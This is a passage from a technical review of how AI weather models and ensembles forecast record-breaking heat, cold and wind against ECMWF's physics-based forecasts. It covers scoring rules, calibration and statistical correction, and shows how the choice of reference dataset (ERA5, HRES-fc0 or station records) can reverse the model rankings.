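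This is a serious limit on the evidence for AI models. The authors describe a forecaster who sees a temperature below the warning level but knows that extreme heat has often followed similar forecasts. That experience exists for moderate extremes, but when a record is set, no earlier case at that place and season has reached the new value, so the forecaster needs a further assumption, such as a formula from extreme-value statistics. The potential CRPS shows that GraphCast's forecasts contain information about records, but not that someone could have turned them into good record forecasts at the time.

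### No neutral score for single-valued forecasts

The two alternative scores also have drawbacks. The threshold-weighted squared error favours models trained to forecast the average, as Biegert and colleagues say about their own test. The potential CRPS favours neither kind of training, but it ignores calibration errors that matter to anyone who uses the forecast without recalibrating it. The researchers leave open whether any score is suitable for single-valued forecasts of extremes.

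Messori and colleagues still conclude that physics-based models forecast records better. Their only systematic evidence for this is the April study. They attribute much of the disagreement over extremes to methods and data, and recommend using proper scores and reporting results for records separately from those for extremes within the range of the training data.

Wessel and colleagues propose comparing ensembles to avoid the problem. Gneiting and colleagues argue that a mismatch between a model's training target and the score matters much less for probabilistic forecasts, because strictly proper scores all reward probabilities that are as precise as possible while still matching how often events occur.

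## Tests of AI ensembles on records

Zhang and colleagues were evaluating AI ensembles by May 2026, according to a talk they gave. In June, they told Dumé that they suspected these ensembles shared the weakness they had found in single-valued AI forecasts. Two other groups published tests in October. Wessel and colleagues found that two AI ensembles forecast record heat better than the IFS ensemble. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that four AI ensembles forecast both record heat and record cold better than the IFS ensemble, with mixed results for wind.

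### How AI models produce an ensemble

GenCast, from Google DeepMind, is a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. In *GenCast*, Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) trained it on ERA5 data for 1979–2018 to remove random noise. For each 12-hour step of a forecast, the model starts with new random noise and refines it in several passes, guided by the two latest states of the atmosphere. It adds the resulting change to the latest state to predict the weather 12 hours later. Thirty steps make a 15-day forecast. Because the noise differs each time, every repeat of the process gives a different possible course of the weather, and 50 repeats make a 50-member ensemble.

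A GenCast member is one possible outcome, so it is not smoothed as an average is. This matters especially for wind, because GraphCast forecasts the west–east and south–north parts of the wind separately, and each forecast is close to an average. If a storm is equally likely to bring a 20 m/s wind from the west or from the south, the average of each part is 10 m/s, and together they give a speed of only 14 m/s. Price and colleagues found that GraphCast's wind speeds were much too low on average, while GenCast's had little bias. Some of the shortfall on wind records in the April study may therefore come from averaging the wind's direction.

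*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's later model, FGN, also known as WeatherNext 2, which needs only one pass through its network for each six-hour step. Before each step, the program draws 32 random numbers and feeds them into layers throughout the network, where they change its calculations in the same way all over the globe. Different draws produce different ensemble members. The same 32 numbers influence all 87 million values in a forecast step, so neighbouring places tend to change together, as they do in real weather.

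Alet and colleagues also trained four networks from different random starting points, and each produces a quarter of the ensemble members. The random numbers represent chance in the weather, while the differences between networks represent uncertainty about what to learn from limited data. Those differences should in principle help with records, because networks that make similar forecasts for familiar weather can make different ones for unfamiliar weather, which widens the forecast range. The researchers did not test this effect on records.

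Before October 2026, these models' forecasts of extremes had been tested on high percentiles, not records. Price and colleagues tested GenCast on temperatures that a place reaches about once in seven years, and it gave better probabilities than the IFS ensemble. FGN then matched GenCast on extreme heat and did better on extreme wind.

### Scoring the probability of a record

The Brier score compares an ensemble's probability of a record, *p*, with the outcome *o*, which is 1 if a record falls and 0 if it does not:

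Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

It ignores how far the record is broken, which the CRPS takes into account. For an ensemble, the CRPS has a simple form:

CRPS = average of |member − outcome| − ½ × average of |member − member|

The second average covers all pairs of members, including each member paired with itself. The first term raises the score when members are far from the outcome, and the second lowers it when members are spread out, so bunching the members together does not improve an ensemble's score when the weather is uncertain. Alet and colleagues trained FGN to minimise this score, using two members at a time.

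To focus on record heat, both October studies use a threshold-weighted CRPS. It replaces every forecast or observed value below the old record with that record, then applies the usual CRPS formula. The table shows two invented four-member ensembles, with an old record of 40 °C.

| Ensemble members (°C) | Actual (°C) | Brier score | Threshold-weighted CRPS (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37, 39, 41, 43 | 42 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
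| 37, 39, 41, 43 | 38 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 36, 37, 38, 39 | 42 | 1 | 2 |
| 36, 37, 38, 39 | 38 | 0 | 0 |

If a record really has a 50% chance, the first ensemble does better on average, with a threshold-weighted CRPS of 0.63 °C against 1 °C for the second. If the chance is 5%, the second does better, with 0.10 °C against 0.40 °C for the first. Both scores are proper, so they avoid the forecaster's dilemma.

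The ensembles in the two studies have 32 to 64 members. Both groups adjust the formulas so that a larger ensemble has no automatic advantage. They report skill, the percentage by which a model's average score is lower than that of the IFS ensemble.

### Record heat in 2022

Wessel and colleagues tested WeatherNext 2 and the operational version of GenCast, which they call WeatherGen. Both models had extra training on HRES-fc0, and neither had trained on data from 2022. The forecasts started at midnight UTC on each day of 2022 and ran for up to five days. All the systems started from ECMWF's operational analysis, and the team scored them against HRES-fc0.

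The table gives the improvement over the IFS ensemble for forecasts three days ahead. "Corrected IFS" is the same ensemble after a statistical adjustment.

| Test | WeatherNext 2 | WeatherGen | Corrected IFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All temperatures, CRPS | 25% | 17% | 14% |
| Hottest 10%, Brier score | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| Record heat, Brier score | 24% | 21% | 14% |

WeatherNext 2 kept its lead when the test narrowed from the hottest 10% of readings to records, and WeatherGen's lead grew. Both leads should have shrunk if AI ensembles failed at the edge of their training data. The 90% confidence intervals for records are narrow, at 23–26% for WeatherNext 2 and 20–22% for WeatherGen. The results for the threshold-weighted CRPS are similar, so the AI ensembles were also better at forecasting how hot it would get.

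A steady lead over the IFS ensemble could still hide a problem if that ensemble got worse at the same rate, and it did get worse in one respect. Wessel and colleagues divided the number of extremes that occurred by the number that each ensemble's probabilities implied. For every 100 readings in the hottest 10% that the IFS ensemble implied, 114 occurred, and for every 100 records it implied, 148 occurred, so it gave records much too little probability.

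The AI ensembles did not have this fault. For every 100 records implied by the forecast probabilities, 97 occurred with WeatherNext 2 and about 95 with WeatherGen. A cap near the old record would leave too little probability beyond it, and more records would occur than the forecasts implied. This result is therefore more direct evidence against a cap than the comparison with the IFS. The margins were also about right. When a record fell, the actual margin was as likely to be in the upper part of the range forecast beyond the record as in the lower part. But these results are averages over all records, and most records only just pass the old value, so they are weak evidence about the few that pass it by a wide margin.

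The AI ensembles' advantage over the IFS shrank at longer forecast ranges. For the hottest 1% of readings, it fell from about 30% at 12 hours to 14–18% at five days. The advantage also varied by region. In forecasts of record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 was about 30% better than the IFS over Asia but only 9–12% better in Australia and the southern mid-latitudes, where WeatherGen had almost no advantage.

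### Records above every member

Wessel and colleagues also counted the records that were hotter than every member of an ensemble. Depending on lead time, this happened for 39–45% of records with the raw IFS ensemble, 9–17% with WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% with WeatherGen. Even when every IFS member was cooler than the outcome, some may still have passed the old record.

Even with a perfect ensemble, some records would be above every member, because selecting records favours days that turned out hotter than expected. In the earlier example, the city's expected temperature is 38 °C, the standard deviation is 2 °C and the old record is 40 °C. The actual temperature is above all 50 members of a perfect ensemble on one day in 51, and nearly all of those days are records. Since records fall on 15.9% of days, the temperature is above every member on about 12% of record days. With 64 members, the figure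 is about 10%.

These calculations are only an illustration, because the share rises steeply for less likely records. They show that a figure of 9–21% need not be a fault, and that the larger AI ensembles have a small advantage on this measure. But the difference between 50 and 64 members is far too small to explain the gap.

Measured by RMSE on observed records, as in the April study, the average of each AI ensemble was also more accurate than the average of the IFS ensemble. The AI errors ranged from 1.4 to 2.9 °C across lead times, compared with 2.8 to 4.1 °C for the IFS. This comparison is fairer than the one with HRES because both forecasts are ensemble averages, but it still leaves out false alarms.

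### Correcting the IFS ensemble

Weather services rarely issue raw ensemble forecasts. They first use past errors to correct them, so the more practical comparison is with a corrected IFS. Wessel and colleagues used a standard method called ensemble model output statistics, or EMOS. For each grid cell and lead time, it replaces the ensemble with a normal distribution:

mean = *a* + *b* × ensemble mean + seasonal terms

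variance = *γ* + *δ* × ensemble variance

The researchers estimated the coefficients from IFS forecasts for 2018 and 2019 and applied them to 2022. If the IFS is always 2 °C too cool in a certain valley, the first equation removes the error. If its ensemble members are too close together, the second equation spreads them out.

The raw IFS ensemble needed both kinds of correction. At short lead times, its spread was only 65–70% of what was needed to match its errors, and observations were above every member much more often than below every member. After correction, only 9–16% of records were above every member, about the same as for WeatherNext 2. Most of the difference in missed records therefore came from errors that simple statistics can remove, so the difference does not show that neural networks represent extreme weather better than physics-based models.

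The correction improved the raw IFS ensemble's Brier score on record heat by 14%, but WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen still scored about 12% and 8% better than the corrected version. These leads were roughly half or less of their leads over the raw ensemble. The corrected ensemble missed few records partly because it now forecast too many. Only 72 occurred for every 100 that its probabilities implied. Wessel and colleagues suggest that the normal distribution gives too much probability to extreme heat.

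The two AI models had already learned from HRES-fc0 how temperatures differ between valleys, coasts and plains, which gives them a similar local correction. The corrected IFS is therefore a better baseline than the uncorrected one. A weather service may still be able to forecast better than the corrected IFS, since services use more elaborate methods, combine several models and have forecasters adjust the results.

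### London, Paris and Brussels in July 2022

Wessel and colleagues illustrate these differences with the heatwave of July 2022, when the United Kingdom passed 40 °C for the first time. They looked at forecasts for noon UTC on 19 July in London, Paris and Brussels. All three cities were hotter than their 1979–2017 records.

For London, the systems gave similar forecasts four and a half days ahead. As the day approached, the IFS members converged on temperatures that were too low. The actual temperature was above every member of the IFS forecasts made 36 and 12 hours ahead. Ensemble forecasts should become more accurate as they become more confident, but here the added confidence was misplaced. The AI ensembles, particularly WeatherGen, still gave substantial probability to temperatures near the actual value.

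All the systems predicted the heat in Paris, but the AI ensembles settled on the right temperature earlier. In Brussels, the AI ensembles were too hot at first but became accurate at shorter lead times, while both the raw and the corrected IFS were too cool at every lead time shown. AI models with a firm limit near past temperatures could not have overestimated the heat in Brussels. The results for the three cities come from a single weather event on one afternoon, so they are weak evidence compared with the global scores.

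### Further beyond the old record

Most records in such tests beat the old value by a small margin, but the April study found the largest errors at large margins. Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore moved the threshold outward in steps, using their measure of record depth. At *k* = 2, for example, the threshold is two local standard deviations beyond the old record. They scored every case at each threshold, including those where the weather stayed below it.

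The researchers tested WeatherNext 2 and three smaller or more openly available systems. ArchesWeatherGen first forecasts the average and then uses a generative network to produce possible departures from it. U-Cast is an image-processing type of network trained first on single forecasts and then briefly on the CRPS. GenCast-mini is a smaller version of GenCast with a coarser grid, and its training data end in 2018, several years before the test.

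The team compared all four AI systems with the IFS ensemble over land in 2022, using ERA5 as the reference and previous records from 1979–2021. The table gives the range of their improvements in the threshold-weighted CRPS.

| Type of record and lead time | At the old record (*k* = 0) | Two standard deviations beyond it (*k* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, 2 days | 18–34% | 55–62% |
| Heat, 10 days | 2–10% | 26–46% |
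| Cold, 2 days | 34–41% | 20–42% |

All four AI ensembles beat the IFS on heat and cold records at every lead time from two to ten days. Their advantage on heat grew as the threshold became more extreme. It should have shrunk if AI models failed beyond their training data and the physics-based model did not. On cold, WeatherNext 2's advantage also grew, but the other three lost some of theirs, and U-Cast fell slightly behind the IFS at ten days and the most extreme threshold.

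The AI ensembles did less well on wind. Two days ahead, three of them were 16–19% better than the IFS at the old record, but GenCast-mini was 29% worse. At ten days and *k* = 2, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were about 5% worse than the IFS, and WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 21% worse. Only ArchesWeatherGen beat the IFS at every depth and lead time. GenCast-mini's poor results may not apply to the full GenCast, whose grid is four times as fine.

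A model's average score did not reliably indicate its score on records. In forecasts two days ahead, ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast scored almost 20% worse than the IFS on wind overall but better on record wind.

### Where the gains came from

A model can improve its score by giving a higher probability to records that are broken or a lower one to records that are not. Van Velthoven and colleagues measured these two effects separately. For heat two days ahead, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement at the old record came from cases where no record was broken. For the other three AI ensembles, such cases made up 54–58% of the improvement.

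When a heat record fell, WeatherNext 2 was slightly worse than the IFS, with an ordinary CRPS of 1.35 °C compared with 1.31 °C. At *k* = 2, its score was 18% worse. Scoring only observed extremes favors forecasts that exaggerate, and the IFS gave heat beyond the deepest threshold about eight times the probability that the outcomes justified. WeatherNext 2 and ArchesWeatherGen gave it about two-thirds of the justified probability, while U-Cast and GenCast-mini gave it more than twice the justified probability.

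The AI lead on deep heat records grew partly because the IFS ensemble increasingly forecast records that did not happen. Avoiding those false alarms is real skill and would matter to a city that pays to open cooling centres, but it does not show that the AI models forecast the most extreme heat better when it arrived. Van Velthoven and colleagues add that the IFS may run warmer than ERA5 in some places, so ordinary hot weather in the IFS could pass an ERA5 record.

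Deep cold records offer better evidence that AI ensembles can forecast beyond past values. At *k* = 2, all four AI ensembles did better than the IFS two days ahead in the cases where the cold occurred, so fewer false alarms cannot explain their advantage. WeatherNext 2's average threshold-weighted CRPS in those cases was 0.38 °C, about half the IFS's 0.74 °C.

The number of cases limits all these findings. The table gives the number of ERA5 readings beyond each threshold, with one reading per grid cell every 12 hours.

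| Threshold | Heat | Cold | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old record | 5,129 | 1,665 | 2,971 |
| One standard deviation beyond | 610 | 446 | 688 |
| Two standard deviations beyond | 28 | 203 | 200 |

A single heatwave that covered 14 grid cells at two successive readings would account for all 28 of the most extreme heat cases. The 203 cold cases are also less independent than they look, because the year's cold records over land were concentrated in South America. The scores at *k* = 2 also include millions of cases without such extremes, so they can show which ensemble gave more false alarms, but they are weak evidence of which one forecasts record-shattering heat better.

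### How the two studies differ

Both studies found that AI ensembles forecast record heat better than the IFS ensemble, by a margin that shrinks at longer lead times, but they differ on the reason. Wessel and colleagues found that the IFS gave records too little probability and that the AI ensembles missed far fewer records than the IFS did. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that the IFS gave deep heat records too much probability and that WeatherNext 2's advantage came almost entirely from avoiding false alarms. Several differences between the studies could explain this contrast.

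| | Wessel and colleagues | Van Velthoven and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main reference data | HRES-fc0 | ERA5 |
| Width of grid cells | 0.25 degrees | 1.5 degrees |
| Old records taken from | 1979–2017, separately for each hour | 1979–2021, midnight and noon UTC together |
| Lead times | 12 hours to 5 days | 2 to 10 days |
| Weather tested | Heat | Heat, cold and wind |

The reference data probably matter most. WeatherNext 2 was trained to reproduce HRES-fc0, and its lead on records is smaller and less consistent when ERA5 is the reference, as Wessel and colleagues also found. The grid could also contribute, because a 1.5-degree cell covers the area of 36 of the smaller cells and blends mountains with valleys, which removes much of the local detail that the raw IFS ensemble gets wrong.

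The time of day is a third possible cause. Wessel and colleagues used hourly records, which include many warm nights, and found the IFS much better calibrated by day than by night. Van Velthoven and colleagues compare each reading with the hotter of the midnight and noon records, which leaves out most night-time heat. This should make the IFS ensemble look better at catching records. Neither group has changed these features one at a time to see which accounts for the difference.

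### One year of forecasts

The two studies also share much of their evidence. Both cover 2022, include WeatherNext 2, and use the IFS ensemble for comparison, so their agreement is not a replication on new weather. The confidence intervals of Wessel and colleagues account for heatwaves that last several days, but they reflect only variation within 2022. That was the third La Niña year in a row, and heat records would occur in different places in a year with different ocean temperatures.

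The evidence is strongest for record heat and cold overall, where AI systems with different designs and training periods all beat the IFS. It is weaker for single regions, where one or two heatwaves can determine the score, and weakest for the largest margins. The studies use temperatures and winds at single moments, so they do not test forecasts of gusts or of how long a heatwave lasts, and they leave out rain.

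Alet and colleagues used 2022 to check WeatherNext 2 while they were designing it, so that year was not an entirely fresh test of the model. They also used 2022 to find and replace one of the model's four networks, which had produced unstable forecasts. The network behind the 2022 forecasts had not trained on that year's weather, but its developers had chosen the design knowing how well it worked in 2022. They do not describe tuning it for records, so the effect on these results is probably small. The other AI systems did as well or better on several of the tests, which also suggests that this advantage was not decisive.

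Since 2022, ECMWF has given the IFS ensemble the finer grid of HRES. In 2022, HRES forecast too many heat records in the test by Biegert and colleagues, while Wessel and colleagues found that the ensemble implied too few. Outperforming the 2022 ensemble therefore does not show how AI ensembles would compare with 50 physics-based runs at the resolution of HRES. A test on 2024 or later would include the finer ensemble and avoid the year that WeatherNext 2's developers had used.

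## How the choice of reference data changes the ranking

Researchers score a forecast by comparing it with the weather that occurred. Thermometers are too sparse to measure this in every grid cell, so most studies use ERA5 or HRES-fc0, which are both estimates. The two datasets often differ on whether a record was broken. For temperature, the choice between them can determine whether HRES or the AI models score better, and it also changes some ensemble results.

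### Why ERA5 and HRES-fc0 differ

*Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast* (Christensen, Barker and colleagues, 2026) describes how ECMWF produces ERA5's temperatures two metres above the ground. ECMWF starts with a short forecast, compares it with weather station reports, and spreads the differences over the surrounding area. Each grid point draws on the 50 nearest stations, so where stations are scarce, a single report can change the temperature over a very large region.

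HRES-fc0, the starting state of an HRES forecast, probably depends less directly on stations. It lacks the extra step that brings surface measurements into ECMWF's official operational analysis, according to *WeatherBench 2* (2023), the paper on the archive that supplied the April study's forecasts.

The model behind ERA5 has grid cells about 31 kilometres wide, compared with about 9 kilometres for HRES-fc0. Researchers put both datasets on the same grid before comparing them, but this cannot restore detail missing from ERA5. If ERA5 merges a valley and the ridges around it into one surface 500 metres above the real valley floor, its valley temperature will be about 2 °C too low. This estimate uses the rate of 4.5 °C per kilometre that ECMWF applies when adjusting station reports for height. On a coast, a wide cell mixes the air over land with the air over the sea.

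HRES-fc0 for 2022 also comes from a much newer version of the IFS than ERA5 does. Wessel and colleagues found that HRES-fc0 gave lower temperatures than ERA5 in South Asia, East Asia and many tropical regions, but higher ones in parts of the Arctic. Van Velthoven and colleagues report that monthly maxima over tropical land are about one local standard deviation lower in HRES-fc0. The heatwaves in India and Pakistan in March 2022 and in China's Yangtze basin that summer are clear in ERA5 but weak in HRES-fc0.

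Some researchers consider HRES-fc0 the better estimate. *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (2024), which introduced Aurora, describes ECMWF's operational analysis as closer to the real weather than ERA5. Wessel and colleagues agree, because HRES-fc0 has a finer grid, newer software and more measurements. But a more accurate reference can still bias the comparison. Messori and colleagues point out that ERA5 can favour the AI models that were trained on it, while the operational analysis can favour HRES.

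### How many records the datasets share

Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 for 2022 and 795,818 in HRES-fc0, using the same ERA5 thresholds for both. Only 317,268 cases were records in both datasets, about half of the ERA5 records and 40% of the HRES-fc0 records. Many of the mismatches fell on similar days and in nearby cells, so the datasets often show the same heatwave but differ in exactly where and when it passed the old record.

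ERA5 and HRES-fc0 agree more often on milder heat than on records. Of the ERA5 readings above the 90th percentile, 65% were also above it in HRES-fc0, while only 51% of ERA5 records were also records in HRES-fc0. Most records beat the old value by a small margin, so a difference of a few tenths of a degree between the datasets is often enough to remove one.

ERA5 and HRES-fc0 still disagree about many records on a coarser grid. With cells 1.5 degrees wide, Van Velthoven and colleagues found that HRES-fc0 confirmed 33% of ERA5's heat records over land in 2020, 52% of its cold records and 71% of its wind records. On this grid ERA5 had more heat records than HRES-fc0, the reverse of the result for 2022 on the fine grid. One likely reason is that many of HRES-fc0's extra hot readings are in mountains and along coasts, where coarse cells average them away.

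### Scoring each model against its own data

Zhang and colleagues scored HRES against HRES-fc0 and the AI models trained on ERA5 against ERA5. One reason to do this is that HRES would have an error before its forecast began if it were scored against ERA5. *WeatherBench 2* reports that the effect of this initial error shrinks with lead time for most variables but persists for temperature near the ground, probably because of a steady offset between the datasets. A weather service can remove a steady offset with a simple correction, so counting it against HRES would reveal little about its forecasting skill.

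The drawback is that the models then have different targets, and choosing the records from only one dataset makes some of those targets harder to hit than others. Suppose the old record is 40 °C and the true temperature reaches 39.5 °C. ERA5 is 1 °C too warm and gives 40.5 °C, so the case counts as a record. HRES-fc0 correctly gives 39.5 °C. A forecast of 39.5 °C is then 1 °C too low against ERA5 but exactly right against HRES-fc0. Choosing the highest values in ERA5 selects many cases like this one.

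The re-run of the 2020 comparison by Van Velthoven and colleagues shows how much the choice of reference data matters. The table gives the RMSE of two-day forecasts on observed records. Each model's errors are measured against its own reference throughout, and only the dataset used to identify the records changes.

| Records chosen from | Model | Heat (°C) | Cold (°C) | Wind (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
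| ERA5 | HRES | 0.87 | 1.25 | 1.16 |
| ERA5 | Three AI models | 1.42–1.48 | 1.91–2.26 | 1.50–1.60 |
| HRES-fc0 | HRES | 1.16 | 1.38 | 1.01 |
| HRES-fc0 | Three AI models | 1.27–1.33 | 1.16–1.39 | 1.03–1.14 |

The first two rows correspond to the April study's main comparison. When the records are defined using HRES-fc0 instead, HRES's lead over the best AI model falls from 0.55 to 0.11 °C for heat and almost disappears for wind. For cold, GraphCast and FuXi overtake HRES. Defining the records separately for each model, using its own reference, restores a clear lead for HRES on heat, cold and wind, but the models are then tested on different sets of cases.

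### One reference for every model

The alternative is to score all the models against the same data. Van Velthoven and colleagues did this for every combination of the two datasets, again for two-day forecasts.

| | Records from ERA5, errors against ERA5 | Records from ERA5, errors against HRES-fc0 | Records from HRES-fc0, errors against ERA5 | Records from HRES-fc0, errors against HRES-fc0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
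| Heat: HRES (°C) | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.66 | 1.16 |
| Heat: AI models (°C) | 1.42–1.48 | 1.40–1.49 | 1.27–1.33 | 1.80–1.90 |
| Cold: HRES (°C) | 2.51 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.38 |
| Cold: AI models (°C) | 1.91–2.26 | 1.69–1.70 | 1.16–1.39 | 1.68–1.86 |
| Wind: HRES (m/s) | 1.35 | 1.16 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| Wind: AI models (m/s) | 1.50–1.60 | 1.43–1.53 | 1.03–1.14 | 1.48–1.60 |

For temperature records identified in ERA5, all three AI models beat HRES when the forecasts are scored against ERA5, but HRES beats all three when they are scored against HRES-fc0. The forecasts and cases are the same, so the change of reference alone reverses the ranking. The ranking also reverses for heat records identified in HRES-fc0. For cold records identified in HRES-fc0, Pangu-Weather stays slightly behind HRES even when scored against ERA5.

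The ranking also reverses when all temperatures over land are included, not just records. Against HRES-fc0, the error is 0.96 °C for HRES and 1.36 °C for GraphCast. Against ERA5, it is 1.60 °C for HRES and 0.98 °C for GraphCast. If the forecast errors were unrelated to the differences between the datasets, these figures would imply that ERA5 and HRES-fc0 typically differ by roughly 1 °C, which is about as large as the two-day forecast errors being compared.

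Changing the reference also changes which model seems better at predicting records. Against ERA5, HRES caught 25% of the heat records, and 35% of its heat-record forecasts were correct. Every AI model did better on both measures. Against HRES-fc0, HRES caught 68% of the heat records, compared with 40–43% for the AI models, and a higher share of its heat-record forecasts were correct than for any AI model.

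For wind, by contrast, HRES has the smaller error on observed records in all four combinations, and it keeps this lead at five and ten days. But when cases are instead chosen because HRES and an AI model both forecast a wind record, every AI model has a smaller error than HRES against ERA5, and the results against HRES-fc0 are mixed. FuXi also has a better balance of precision and recall than HRES on the ERA5 wind records. HRES's lead on observed records could therefore still be partly due to the forecaster's dilemma, which changing the reference data does not remove.

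These figures come from the coarse grid, which may put HRES at a disadvantage. On the fine grid, HRES still had lower errors than the operational AI models on observed records when Biegert and colleagues scored them all against HRES-fc0. Neither they nor Zhang and colleagues report the same fine-grid test with ERA5 as the reference for all the models.

### Ensemble rankings also move

WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen beat the IFS ensemble on record heat when Wessel and colleagues scored the forecasts against HRES-fc0. Against ERA5, the AI ensembles' lead was much smaller and sometimes reversed. They still had better Brier scores for records 84 hours ahead, at noon UTC, when it is daytime over most land, but the IFS ensemble had better scores 72 hours ahead, at midnight UTC.

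When scored against ERA5, the AI ensembles did worse than the IFS mostly because of records that exist only in HRES-fc0. They gave these cases much higher probabilities than the IFS did, which improves their scores against HRES-fc0 but counts as false alarms against ERA5. Over mountains, switching to ERA5 removed most of the AI ensembles' advantage, because they had learned the finer temperature pattern in HRES-fc0 that ERA5 smooths out.

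The statistically corrected IFS shows the same dependence. When the researchers fitted the correction to ERA5, the corrected IFS had a better CRPS than both AI ensembles for all temperatures in ERA5. When they fitted it to HRES-fc0, it did no better against ERA5 than the raw ensemble. Likewise, the version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 did worst of all the models against HRES-fc0 in 2020 but clearly beat the IFS ensemble against ERA5. A large part of these scores therefore measures how well a system reproduces the local temperatures of one particular dataset.

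Van Velthoven and colleagues found a similar split in forecasts for 2022. They scored two-day forecasts of all temperatures against HRES-fc0. The CRPS of ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini, which were trained on ERA5, was 43–61% worse than that of the IFS ensemble. The CRPS of WeatherNext 2, which was also trained on HRES-fc0, was 31% better.

The three ERA5-trained ensembles also generally fell behind the IFS in forecasting heat at the old record. They mostly regained the lead at higher thresholds, so the AI advantage grows with more extreme heat even when ERA5 is not the reference. However, only 21 readings in HRES-fc0 passed the threshold two standard deviations above the old record, and both tests take their thresholds from ERA5, which may put the IFS at a disadvantage.

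When scored against HRES-fc0, WeatherNext 2 and ArchesWeatherGen beat the IFS for cold records at every depth and lead time, but U-Cast and GenCast-mini sometimes lost their advantage. For wind, WeatherNext 2 beat the IFS, ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast roughly matched it, and GenCast-mini did worse.

### A check against weather stations

Using station measurements avoids having to choose between two gridded estimates. Wessel and colleagues compared the 2022 heat forecasts with readings from 5,778 stations in HadISD, a quality-checked collection of weather reports. They defined records separately for each station, month and hour, using the station's readings from 1979–2017. They took each station's forecast from the nearest land cell within 30 kilometres.

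The AI ensembles again beat the raw IFS ensemble. The table gives the improvement in the Brier score for record heat.

| Lead time | WeatherNext 2 | WeatherGen |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 10% | 7% |
| 84 hours | 19% | 16% |

At 72 hours, these gains are less than half as large as those against HRES-fc0. The AI ensembles still outperform the IFS, whereas the IFS does better at this lead time when ERA5 is the reference. The thresholds come from the stations, so this advantage cannot result from comparing HRES-fc0 with records from ERA5.

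Between 50% and 52% of the station records were hotter than any AI ensemble member predicted, compared with 62–63% for the IFS ensemble. Ensembles may miss station records partly because a thermometer measures one spot, while a forecast describes a whole grid cell. If a station stands in a valley that is always hotter than the cell around it, a good forecast for the cell can still be too cool for the station.

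The stations are also not fully independent of the forecasts, because both ERA5 and HRES-fc0 use reports from them. Station coverage is uneven, so the result reflects densely observed regions more than the rest of the world's land. The result is also limited to heat in one year.

AI models do not always come out ahead when forecasts are compared with station data. Messori and colleagues cite a study of winds in California in which AI models were only about as good as HRES against station data, and clearly worse than a high-resolution regional physics-based model. Zhang's and Biegert's groups each suggested testing their own results against direct measurements. Wessel's group did use station data, but to compare ensembles, so their test does not show how HRES compares with single-valued AI forecasts.

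### Correcting the score for errors in the reference

A further option is to adjust the score for mistakes in the reference. Wessel and colleagues treat one dataset as the truth and the other as a faulty copy of it. Let *f* be the forecast probability of an extreme, and let *y* be 1 if the copy shows the extreme and 0 if it does not. The basic form of the corrected Brier score is

corrected score = (*f* − *y*)² + *r* × [(*f* − *y*)² − (*f* − 1 + *y*)²] ÷ (1 − *r*₀ − *r*₁)

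Here *r*₀ is the chance that the copy shows an extreme that did not happen, and *r*₁ is the chance that it misses one that did. The value of *r* is *r*₀ when *y* is 0 and *r*₁ when *y* is 1.

Suppose a record was broken, the forecast gave it an 80% probability, *r*₀ is 1% and *r*₁ is 50%. The forecast's score against the truth would be 0.2², or 0.04. The copy shows the record half the time, which gives a corrected score of −0.57, and misses it the other half, which gives 0.65. The average is 0.04, so the errors in the copy cancel out over many cases.

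The researchers used a version of the correction in which the chance of a mistake also depends on the forecast. With it, the AI ensembles predicted extreme heat three days ahead better than the IFS ensemble did, whichever dataset the researchers used as the reference.

This adds less support than it seems to. With ERA5 as the truth, the corrected score estimates how the forecasts would perform against ERA5, which the researchers could also calculate directly. When they did, the IFS performed better at the highest thresholds. The estimate may differ because the method pools all grid cells, even though the datasets differ most in particular places such as mountains, and because it sorts the forecasts into only ten probability bands. The estimate also becomes unreliable when the extremes in the two datasets overlap too little.

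### False heat over Ethiopia

Both references can also contain errors that comparing them would not reveal. Christensen and colleagues started GraphCast from ERA5 every six hours in 2014–2016 and examined its errors after a single step. On about 7% of dates, at 06 UTC, its forecasts for the Ethiopian Highlands were up to 5 °C colder than ERA5 because of errors in ERA5, not in the forecasts.

The error came from the timing of station reports. Several Ethiopian stations often send no report at 06 UTC, which is 9 a.m. there, but send one at 09 UTC, which is noon. ECMWF's method accepts reports up to three hours early or late, so it compared a noon temperature with a forecast for 9 a.m. It normally rejects a report that differs from the forecast by more than 7.5 °C, which removed most of the noon readings. When one fell just within the limit, it raised the estimated morning temperature across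 a region about 1,000 kilometres wide.

The problem appeared on only 1.5% of dates at midnight UTC and 0.2% at noon, the hours that the main record tests use, so it can hardly have changed their rankings. Errors in the early decades of ERA5 could matter more, because old records come from those years. The researchers saw many other suspicious features in their 1980 and 1990 comparisons. A falsely hot reading from 1980 could set a threshold so high that a real record in 2020 would not count.

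The false heat in GraphCast's training data had little effect on its forecasts. On mornings without the fault, its forecasts for the region were only 0.14 °C too warm on average. Although this is good forecasting, scoring against ERA5 would penalise GraphCast for it on the mornings when ERA5 was wrong.

ECMWF's official operational analysis has the same fault, so a temperature can be wrong even when ERA5 and that analysis agree on it. HRES-fc0 may not have this particular error because it lacks the extra surface step.

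### Findings that hold under every reference

Whether HRES forecasts temperature records more accurately than the AI models depends on the reference data, and so does whether the AI models forecast too few heat records. In the coarse-grid comparison by Van Velthoven and colleagues, GraphCast forecast half as many heat records as there were in ERA5, but 95% as many as in HRES-fc0. Pangu-Weather and FuXi forecast more heat records than there were in HRES-fc0.

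The shortage of cold and wind records in the AI forecasts depends less on the choice of reference data. Two days ahead, the AI models forecast 561–694 cold records, compared with 1,084 in ERA5 and 1,214 in HRES-fc0. They forecast 1,096–1,344 wind records, compared with 2,676 in ERA5 and 5,096 in HRES-fc0. HRES also keeps its smaller error on observed wind records throughout this comparison.

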